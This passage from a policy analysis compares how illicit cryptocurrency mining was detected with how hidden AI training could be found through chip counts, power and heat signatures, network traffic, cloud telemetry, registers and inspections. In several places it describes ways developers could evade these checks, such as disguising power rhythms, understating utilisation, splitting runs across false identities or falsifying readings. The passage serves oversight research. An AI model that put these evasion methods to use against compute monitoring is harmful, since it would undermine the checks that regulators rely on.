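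Payments can also stop while the mining continues. Monero changed its puzzle in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019. Only 28% of the campaigns were still active after the first change, 11% after the second and 4% after the third. Some of the rest had probably ended for other reasons, since most campaigns lasted less than a year. But a machine whose software nobody had updated would have kept working on the old puzzle, earning nothing and still using its owner's electricity. Anyone counting only payments would have thought it had stopped.

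Reporting wallets to mining pools had less effect than researchers hoped. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported Freebuf's wallets in September 2018. Two were banned the next month, and Freebuf's operators then moved to another pool. Other pools refused to ban any wallets. MineXMR was helpful, but it banned only wallets with many connections.

### What the owner and the pool contribute

These methods work best when the owner of the machine wants to detect mining. Performance counters are useful only if somebody installs software to read them, and a traffic detector can run only on a network whose administrator allows it. At the university in Rio, staff could search a computer because the university owned it, even when the person mining was sitting in front of it. People who mine on their own machines have no reason to install a detector, and nobody else can search those machines without legal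 authority.

The traffic methods also need a standard protocol. Shi and colleagues needed only four forms of greeting to check for pools, because pools that want to attract members have to work with common mining software. A group that wrote its own software and communicated only with its own servers could use any format. Researchers would then have no traffic to train a detector on and no greeting to send.

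Measuring illicit mining as a whole is possible only if miners collect their pay in a small number of places. For each of the main currencies that Shi and colleagues studied, the ten largest pools had more than 92% of the hashrate. Miners must give these pools some identifier to collect a reward, but outsiders can trace the payments only if the pool publishes them. MinerGate, a pool whose members log in with an e-mail address, doesn't publish its payments. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found nearly 5,000 of its members' addresses in malware but could not tell how much any of those members had earned.

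## Can the total amount of AI training be estimated as mining was?

Cambridge's estimate of Bitcoin's electricity use starts from the hashrate, which anyone can work out from the public ledger. AI training has no such ledger. The closest substitute is a count of the chips that could do the training, which gives a fair idea of how much computing power exists but little information about how people use it.

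### Why training has no hashrate

Anyone can check a Bitcoin block immediately, and the odds that a guess will win are public, so how often new blocks appear shows roughly how much work all the miners are doing.

A finished AI model has no such known odds, so nobody can tell from the model how many operations went into it or how many abandoned attempts came first. A developer can also keep the model secret. Even a complete list of released models would leave out a great deal of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that in 2024 OpenAI spent most of its research computing on experiments rather than final training runs, and that other developers seem to do the same.

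A developer can prove that a particular run took place, but checking the proof is slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a method in which an inspector reruns parts of the training and compares the results. The inspector needs the developer's data and code, and a computer cluster that both sides trust. Rerunning 1% of the Covenant-72B run would take about 5 × 10^21 operations, or a week's work for eight H100s at half their peak speed. The inspector would have good evidence about that run, but none about undeclared runs.

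### What is left of Cambridge's formula

Cambridge multiplies the hashrate by the energy per guess and an allowance for overhead. The equivalent for AI would be

power = training operations per second × energy per operation × overhead

| Part of the calculation | Bitcoin | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Public, from the difficulty and the pace of blocks | Unknown unless developers disclose it |
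| Energy per unit of output | Known for each model of ASIC | Known at peak speed, but varies with the work |
| Overhead | PUE of 1.01 to 1.20 | Site uses about twice the chips' rated power |
| Profitability threshold | Rules out old machines | Rules out very little |

The overhead is the easiest part to carry over. The factor of two comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and covers servers and networking as well as cooling, so it is broader than PUE. Dividing a developer's total power by its computing capacity also gives a figure that includes this overhead. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. The same calculation gives 1.9 kilowatts for 2023, when OpenAI's chips were less efficient.

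Chip specifications can also help estimate AI training, but they are less useful than they were for mining. An ASIC that is switched on spends nearly all its time guessing, while an AI chip may spend much of its time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90%. Training software also often repeats calculations to avoid storing the results, so a chip may perform more operations than the model needs.

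The profitability threshold doesn't work for AI training because it relied on every miner earning the same amount per terahash. Nobody pays a standard price for a training operation. A company may train at a loss for years in the hope of later sales, and a government may not care about sales.

Electricity is also a much smaller part of the cost of AI training than of mining. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one of their calculations. At 1.1 kilowatts and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 5.5 cents an hour, less than 3% of the rent. Doubling the electricity price would have made many miners switch off, but it would hardly affect an AI developer's choice of chips.

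Spending is still a useful check where somebody reports it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. At $2 an hour, that would rent about 900,000 H100s for a year, which is plausible for a company whose capacity grew from roughly 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents during 2025. This method resembles Digiconomist's estimate of mining from miners' income, but OpenAI's bills, unlike miners' income, are not public.

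Power cuts can't be used to estimate the total either, because there is no public figure for AI training that would fall when a region loses power. A developer can usually restart an interrupted run from a saved copy, and with a method like Decoupled DiLoCo the other sites keep training.

### Counting chips instead

It makes sense to count AI chips because, as Baker and colleagues point out, they are fairly specialised and take up a lot of physical space when used at scale. Data and algorithms take up little space, and electricity has many other uses.

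The most detailed public count is Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes how the group estimates the total, and its ownership data then divide the total among buyers:

1. The researchers estimate sales from chip companies' revenue, average prices and any shipment figures the companies disclose. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, they use information from Broadcom, which supplies them.
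2. They convert each chip to H100-equivalents by comparing its peak speed with an H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, counts as about 2.3.
3. They add up the sales since 2022. They don't subtract retired chips, because sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of the total.
4. They assign chips to owners. Google's and Amazon's own designs go to those companies, and Huawei's go to Chinese customers as a group. For Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI computing power, they combine the company's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending.
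5. Whatever is left goes into a category called "Other".

The fourth step takes considerable judgement. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. Epoch AI raised the share to about 13% for 2025, because at 11% Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than before, which seemed unlikely while Meta was expanding its AI data centres. The adjustment is reasonable, but two percentage points of Nvidia's sales that year amounted to more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

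Most of the sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The count leaves out smaller chip designers and covers only dedicated AI chips, so it excludes the consumer graphics cards that made up most of the machines in the Pluralis-8B run.

Cambridge's researchers never had to count ASICs this way, since they could tell from the hashrate how much mining there was. If Canaan had misreported the sales that Neumueller used to check the age of miners' machines, the estimate of the machines' efficiency might have been less accurate, but the hashrate would have been the same. An error in Nvidia's sales figures, however, directly changes the estimated total of AI chips.

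### How many chips have a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. These figures appear to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's own total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100-equivalents.

Most of these chips belong to five companies. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

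Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to buyers in China and 3.36 million are with other owners. Few of these are likely to be hidden. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the "Other" category includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the 4.5 million could be traced with more work, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, though this is a rough judgement that isn't based on a search.

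These figures are well out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (sales data last updated 24 November 2026) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the total would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter alone came to 2 million.

### A bound on hidden AI computing

Chips that nobody has traced can't use more electricity than it takes to run all of them:

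hidden power ≤ untraced chips × power per chip

At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the result depends mainly on which chips count as untraced:

| Chips counted as untraced | H100-equivalents | Power | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without a named owner, end of 2025 | 4.5 million | 4.9 GW | 43 TWh |
| The same, without those in China | 3.4 million | 3.7 GW | 32 TWh |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's rough remainder | 1 million | 1.1 GW | 10 TWh |
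| The same share of 50 million, end of 2026 | 2.5 million | 2.8 GW | 24 TWh |

If the untraced chips were mostly old ones, they would need more power, perhaps 1.9 gigawatts for a million H100-equivalents.

One gigawatt is a small part of the world's AI computing, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts at tens of gigawatts, and about a twentieth of what Bitcoin mining uses. But a million H100-equivalents running at half their peak speed would perform about 10^21 operations a second, enough to finish a run 200 times the size of Covenant-72B in 28 hours. If the developer split them among 10,000 sites, the run would last about a week, because by Epoch AI's extrapolation it would take six times as much computing.

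The bound is also less certain than it looks. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. According to its *Changelog* (2026), the error had inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten's whole remainder. It isn't clear whether their figure of 20.2 million includes the correction.

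Many chips that have been sold are not yet running, either. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, only 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. The other 4 to 8 million were with server manufacturers, in transit or waiting to be switched on. Because so many chips are out of use for legitimate reasons, an investigator can't assume that a missing shipment is running in secret.

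### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling to China provide a separate check on how many chips are missing from the records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two approaches. In the first, the researchers added up the diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for allegations that might be wrong and chips that might never have reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave 530,000. In the second, they multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the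 amount each was likely to sell, which gave 700,000.

The two results are close, but both ranges are wide. The share of smuggling that gets noticed is a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. TNB's count of illegal mines in Malaysia had the same weakness.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Comparing these trade records is much like comparing a transformer's meter with the customers' meters. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it could also include servers that the two countries classified differently.

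The bound on untraced chips leaves out any that their recorded owner no longer has. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. All 136,000 would have been listed in sales records as Megaspeed's.

Governments could replace some of this estimation with a register of individual chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a register as feasible in the near term and says officials could already use customs data to look for smuggling routes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips, and distributed training lets many sites work as one. A register would be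 most reliable for new chips. Officials would still have to find the millions already sold and check periodically that registered chips were where their owners said.

### Owning chips and training with them

Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't give the amount of training. Epoch AI states that its data track "ownership, not usage". OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The bound would not cover a secret training run on chips rented from Microsoft, because those chips have a known owner.

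The same chip can also train a model in the morning and answer users' questions in the afternoon. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and training on one side and serving its users on the other. This makes it possible to attempt a very rough total:

1. The five developers that Epoch AI studied (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all of them divided it as OpenAI did, 3.1 million went to research and training.
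2. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, everyone else had about 10 million. Suppose they used anywhere from none to half of these for research and training.
3. The total is then between 3.1 and 8 million H100-equivalents, or 3.4 to 8.8 gigawatts.

The top of this range is 2.6 times the bottom, compared with almost five times for Cambridge's range in January 2024. But Cambridge calculated its bounds from a measured hashrate and a list of real machines, while this range comes from applying one company's split to four others and guessing at the rest.

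Inspectors with access to a data centre could estimate its training much more accurately. In a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active and compare that with how many hours the operator's declared work should have taken. If the two match, there was no time left for a secret training run.

Total training is difficult to estimate because an operator could hide some of it by understating utilisation. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours, and declares a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations. At 50% utilisation, the run accounts for every hour. If the operator had secretly reached 60%, the declared run would have taken only 8.3 million chip-hours. The other 1.7 million would be enough for about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 14 times the Covenant-72B run.

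An inspector could assume very high utilisation to be safe, but then an honest operator with less efficient software couldn't account for all its hours. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips' power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) has since shown that a passive power meter can detect synchronous training hidden among work declared as answering users. All these checks require access to sites the inspectors already know about, whereas Cambridge estimated the world's mining without entering any mines.

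### Training runs with a public ledger

Some decentralised runs, such as Covenant-72B, leave a public record on a blockchain. At its full size of 20 participants, each using at least eight B200 chips, that run had at least 160 chips. An outsider can estimate how much training took place by combining such a record with the published size of the model and the amount of text it was trained on.

The validator's scores in Covenant-72B show that somebody did worthwhile training, but unlike a hashrate, they don't show how many operations it took. Two participants could submit equally good updates after using different amounts of computing. The number of participants doesn't give an upper limit on the number of chips either, because the requirement of eight B200s was a minimum.

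A developer who wants to hide a run can also simply train the model without joining any public network.

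## Would power, heat and network monitoring find AI training sites?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips to an owner but had located the buildings for only 15%, partly because it looked only for large sites. To find undeclared sites, an investigator would need the kinds of evidence that exposed cryptocurrency miners: heat, electricity use, network traffic or informants. How useful this evidence is depends on the size of the sites and on whether the developer owns or rents its chips.

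### What a data centre looks like from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre can get before outsiders can no longer recognise it. They considered three sizes, at about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent:

- At 10 MW (10,000 H100-equivalents), a data centre usually gets rid of its heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The building itself can be as small as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings over 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd in a satellite image.
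- At 1 MW, operators more often use air-cooled chillers. These are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too.
- At 100 kW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Its outdoor units look like ordinary packaged air conditioning, which 43% of US commercial buildings have.

Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In a 2025 test, it found every site above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

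Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10 MW are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They warn that this figure rests on their analysis alone. A more thorough search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. They don't think anyone can fully rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

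Drones and aircraft take much sharper images than satellites, but only of a building's exterior, and a foreign government can refuse to let them fly. Sensors that detect vibration from fans and compressors have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspected site but can't be used to search a country.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues were more hopeful about heat in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They thought AI chips give off so much heat that infrared images could reveal large sites even in disguised buildings. Scher and Thiergart add that a data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run continuously. But evidence of heat does not always show what is producing it. Police in the West Midlands had good evidence of heat when they raided a suspected cannabis farm, which turned out to be a Bitcoin mine.

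The mines in the earlier cases covered the whole range of sizes:

| Mines | Average power per site | How they came to light |
|---|---|---|
| US mines of known capacity on EIA's list | about 100 MW | Company statements and the press |
| Projects closed in Inner Mongolia in 2021 | about 17 MW | Mainly their electricity supply |
| Mines that TNB had found in Malaysia by 2021 | about 120 kW | Electricity theft |
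| Mining addresses in Jiangsu | 2.4 kW | Traffic to known pools |

The American and Inner Mongolian sites were mostly well above 10 MW. The average Malaysian mine was about the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect a data centre to have no distinctive external features. TNB still found thousands of Malaysian mines because the miners were stealing electricity.

### Steady loads and paid bills

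An AI developer has little reason to steal electricity. At the prices used in the last section, power makes up less than 3% of the cost of renting an H100, so theft would save very little and might prompt an inspection. If the developer pays for its power, the energy delivered to the building matches the energy billed, so TNB's comparison of the two would not reveal the site.

An investigator can search a utility's records for customers with large loads that hardly change between day and night. The list of customers above 10 MW would be fairly short. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The list would also include mines, smelters, paper mills, chip factories, and big hospitals and universities. A 100 kW site could hide among millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone.

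The utility has to cooperate, which makes this method hard to use against a foreign government. A developer that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records.

Wasil and colleagues suggested measuring the electricity that reaches a data centre, or obtaining grid data through espionage, and using it to estimate how much computing the site does. Economists had similarly used electricity figures to check China's reported growth. A site that draws 11 MW could run about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would perform roughly 4 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at half their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The true total could be far lower, and the calculation can't distinguish training from other work.

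Even in 2024, Wasil and colleagues expected such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. They also noted that a developer could spread its computing over several smaller sites.

Scher and Thiergart also list power-grid analysis among the ways to find large AI data centres, and estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. They are much less hopeful about finding dispersed training. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is probably too little to reveal a secret data centre.

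This method will also become less effective as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt increases by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, computing that now needs 10 MW would need 1 MW in about five years.

### When most alarms are false

Small sites are hard to find partly because there are so many innocent buildings like them. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings with similar steady loads, and 100 of them contain hidden AI chips. The base rate is therefore 0.1%. A test catches 95% of the hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

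1. Of the 100 hidden sites, the test flags 95.
2. Of the 99,900 innocent buildings, it flags 999.
3. Inspectors receive 1,094 alerts, and 9% of them are correct.

Inspectors would have to visit eleven or twelve buildings for each hidden site they found. That would be expensive but may be feasible, given that TNB and its partners found around 2,300 illegal mines a year. But with a million similar buildings, the same test would produce almost 10,000 false alarms while finding the same 95 sites.

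A second test can change this completely, provided that its mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes of the first. If it is equally accurate, then

odds after both tests = odds before × (95% / 1%) × (95% / 1%)

The odds that a building is a hidden site start at 1 to 999. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 95, so two positive results raise them to about 9 to 1.

| Screening | Hidden sites flagged | Innocent buildings flagged | Correct alerts |
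|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Two independent tests | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two tests, where half the first test's false alarms also fool the second | 90 | 500 | 15% |

Thermal imaging adds little to power records because nearly all the electricity a building uses turns into heat, so a warehouse with suspicious power use will probably look suspicious in thermal images too. Koopmanschap and Barten prefer to combine power records with ordinary satellite or aerial images, since a data centre that looks like a normal building may still use an abnormal amount of power. Network traffic might be an even better complement to power records. For example, a cold-storage warehouse also needs steady power, but its operator has no reason to send gigabytes to another warehouse every half hour.

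The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* comes close to the accuracy in the example. In each step of training, the chips compute and then exchange results, so a site's power use rises and falls about once a second, and the detector looks for this pattern. In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide, it recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

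The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. Only one hid much from the detector, and only in an extreme form. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In small experiments, training with this disguise took 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing.

If that performance carried over to the 100,000 buildings, inspectors would get 87 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. But the detector needs at least two readings a second, and TNB's smart meters take one every half hour. Somebody would have to install a faster meter at every building, so the method suits sites that inspectors already know or suspect.

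The detector's real false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility with many chips. Other machinery with a regular cycle can set it off, as can some legitimate AI work, such as answering a large batch of questions. Watching for longer wouldn't remove these false alarms, because the regular cycles would continue.

A dispersed run should show the same rhythm at any site where several chips synchronise at every step, though the simulations didn't include a dispersed run. A site with a single chip has nothing to synchronise with. When the researchers measured one A100, the rhythm changed its power use by only about 0.4%.

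### Traffic without a known pool

Splitting a training run among many sites makes each one less conspicuous, but the developer then has to send data between them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect network monitoring to be of little use in finding a single hidden data centre, because the chips exchange nearly all their data inside the building. In a dispersed run, some of that data has to cross the public internet or a private line.

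In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found through modelling that developers could do large training runs on sites below proposed registration thresholds. Rahman believes heat and power would not reveal these sites, so investigators would have to rely on network monitoring and on seeing the sites in person.

An AI training site's traffic would be much heavier than a miner's. In Jiangsu, the average mining address exchanged about 30 kilobits a second with a pool, or 0.3 gigabytes a day. A participant in the Covenant-72B training run uploaded about two gigabytes in each round of roughly 21 minutes. That is about 136 gigabytes a day, more than 400 times the mining address's traffic, not counting downloads from other participants.

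Heavy traffic is weaker evidence of AI training than a thin stream to a known mining pool is of mining. A company that makes videos or backs up its computers every night could upload as much. Chinese officials also had a list of pool addresses, but a private training group can use unlisted ones. Covenant-72B's participants stored their updates with a commercial company, so at first sight they would have looked like its other customers. Private training sites also lack the standard opening message that identifies mining pool traffic.

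The timing of data exchanges may help identify training sites. A miner stays in contact with its pool for as long as the machine runs, while training sites exchange data in bursts. Kryś and colleagues cite INTELLECT-1, a model that volunteers trained over the internet in 2024, with one exchange every 38 minutes. Large, evenly spaced uploads would be a reasonable clue, but Kryś and colleagues note that developers could lengthen the gaps to obscure the pattern.

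An internet provider that saw both ends of the traffic between two sites would have better evidence than one that saw only uploads. If two ordinary buildings sent each other gigabytes at the same moments for weeks, the traffic would be less likely to be a backup. If the sites used different providers, as they probably would in different countries, the providers would have to compare records.

### What cloud companies can see

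The owner of a hijacked computer can examine it for signs of mining. A cloud company can do much the same with the AI chips it rents out, because it owns the hardware, can measure what the chips are doing and knows who is paying.

It can also recognise training quite reliably without reading the customer's code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine routine readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It was built from 1,404 runs on nine chip models to separate training from other work, including 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other work as training. When training was disguised in the most difficult ways that the classifier hadn't seen before, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

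The classifier's method resembles that of Gangwal and colleagues, who used processors' internal counters to find hidden mining. With either method, somebody in full control of the machine could falsify the readings. Cloud customers usually don't have that control, but a developer that owns its chips does, so Rahman and Tajdari say a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware to trust the readings.

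A sensor outside the chip avoids some of this trouble. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured the current to a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. Using five-second recordings, its classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that weren't in the classifier's training data. This method still requires someone to get close enough to the chip to attach a probe.

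A mining program on an office computer is suspicious by itself, but many of a cloud company's customers rent AI chips to train models, so recognising training isn't enough. The company also needs to know whether several modest, legal-looking jobs belong to one large run that the developer has split up to avoid a legal limit. Splitting a run this way is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones that the bank doesn't have to report.

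Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could detect it. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- These companies can record how many operations a job performs, how fast its machines exchange data and how much data goes in and out, without looking at the code.
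- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months, since a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

The detection itself is mostly addition:

1. The company flags every job that has enough operations, speed or bandwidth to be part of a large training run. Seferis and Fist suggest that if the law applies from 10^26 operations, the flag could start at 10^24.
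2. It adds up each customer's flagged jobs that ran one after another.
3. It adds up those that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data.
4. It combines the two kinds, in case the customer used both. If any total crosses the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough for a frontier run, somebody investigates.

If a customer split a run of 10^26 operations into 50 equal jobs, each job would perform 2 × 10^24 operations. All 50 would be flagged, and together they would reach the limit.

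Seferis and Fist also have a good answer to the worry about disguises. A customer can add fake activity to a job, but the real training still needs the same operations and the same exchange of data, so the disguise can't bring the job below the thresholds. This approach produces more false alarms, which they accept because so few companies can afford a frontier run. In the earlier example, investigators would choose among a short list of large customers instead of 100,000 buildings.

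The paper acknowledges that the method fails if the separate jobs can train with almost no exchange of data. It considers this unlikely, partly because the low-communication experiments it cites involved models of at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, has since been trained with such methods. But participants in that training run exchanged gigabytes in every round, so low-communication training still leaves a good deal of traffic to detect.

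Some of the other assumptions look weaker. Low-communication training lets a developer use several smaller clusters, so the relevant companies may include many of the dozens of smaller cloud firms that Epoch AI puts in its "Other" category. The procedure also adds up jobs by customer, so a developer with several false identities could defeat it unless the companies noticed that the identities were linked. TNB's trouble with forged documents suggests that some developers would try this.

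Kryś and colleagues doubt that cloud companies are ready, because work on customer checks and monitoring is advancing too slowly to deal with the risk. Seferis and Fist concede that companies so far only partly share information about computing jobs, and consider the obstacle mainly political. Sharing mattered in the supercomputer break-ins of 2020, when staff at Bath and Edinburgh began looking because other centres had warned them.

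A cloud company also has less incentive to investigate than a victim of cryptojacking, who pays for the electricity and gets nothing. The company earns money from every hour that a suspicious customer trains, so it may not look very hard unless the law requires it to.

### Tip-offs, registers and inspections

Much of the evidence against miners came from people. Neighbours complained, a TikTok video exposed a shopping mall full of machines, and nine men arrested in Selangor told the police about other sites.

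Several proposals for AI would encourage insiders to come forward. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and in 2018 the commission awarded $83 million to three people who had reported the misuse. Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular interviews with employees, since an employer might stop staff from contacting the authorities.

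Dispersing a run gives investigators more chances to find a site. If each of 100 sites had only a 5% chance of being found, independent of the others, the probability of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. In practice the chances are not independent, because the same few trusted people might look after many sites. But one of those people could then reveal several sites, as happened in Selangor.

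The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a similar argument in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). MIRI has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. It expects that a secret network would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and thinks that no developer could be sure that everyone involved would keep quiet. Smaller runs would need fewer sites and fewer people.

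Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one site might be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger training run. The police in Selangor didn't have this problem, because stealing electricity made each mine illegal whether or not it was connected to the others.

A register could make it illegal simply to run an undeclared site. MIRI's proposed agreement would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered. Sixteen H100s would draw about 18 kW, while the registration threshold for mines in Texas is 75 MW, more than 4,000 times higher. MIRI has since tightened its definition of a cluster, and estimates that this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Scher and Thiergart suggest a possible threshold of 1 MW for registering data centres, which would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites.

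A mine in Texas can drop off the state's list when it switches to AI, so regulators have a reason to track chips as well as buildings. A chip register would still cover a chip after its owner moved it to another building or used it for different work, provided that somebody updated and checked the entry. MIRI's plan begins by locating most existing chips, so that a developer would have few untracked ones to collect.

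Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI chips could also report unauthorised training. They cite as a precedent Nvidia graphics cards whose firmware and drivers could detect Ethereum mining. However, they expect some developers to evade such reporting by modifying the firmware or using sophisticated forms of distributed training.

Inspectors eventually need to be able to enter the building. Cryptocurrency mining inspectors mostly worked in their own countries, with police. For AI, MIRI and Wasil et al. propose challenge inspections, which one country can demand at short notice when it suspects another of breaking an agreement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has such a procedure. Baker et al. propose using satellite images, news reports, social media and records from suppliers of data centre equipment to choose which sites to inspect.

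An inspector who found AI chips would still need logs, measurements or access to the software to determine what the chips were being used for. MIRI hopes that inspecting one site would turn up evidence of its links to others, even if the developer had tried to disguise the traffic between them.

MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a secret network could survive all these measures together, assuming the United States and China enforce the agreement jointly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that most of the hardware mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty still need research, and that the mechanisms governments could use now are of limited help with a treaty.

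### Method by method

| Method | What it needed in mining | Does AI training supply it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing delivered and billed power | Electricity theft, and meters close to the customers | No, because developers can pay their bills | Does not transfer |
| Searching for steady loads | A cooperative utility and few similar customers | Only at large sites that use the grid | Gives leads at about 10 MW, little at 100 kW |
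| Heat and aerial or satellite images | A hot or unusual building | Usually at 10 MW, rarely at 1 MW or below | Useful for large sites |
| Power cuts | A public measure of total output | No | Does not transfer |
| Traffic monitoring | Known pools and a standard protocol | Dispersed runs send a lot of data, but to private addresses | Useful as a second signal |
| Examining the machines | An owner who wants to find the activity | Yes for rented chips, if cloud companies have a reason to look | Promising for rented chips, weak for privately owned ones |
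| Tip-offs | People who know about the site and are willing to talk | Yes, and more sites usually involve more people | Transfers well |
| Registers | Honest operators, or penalties that matter | Partly, and sellers can register new chips | Helps narrow the search |
| Inspections | A right to enter, and machines with an obvious purpose | Entry abroad needs an agreement, and AI chips have many uses | Transfers, but inspectors need more access |
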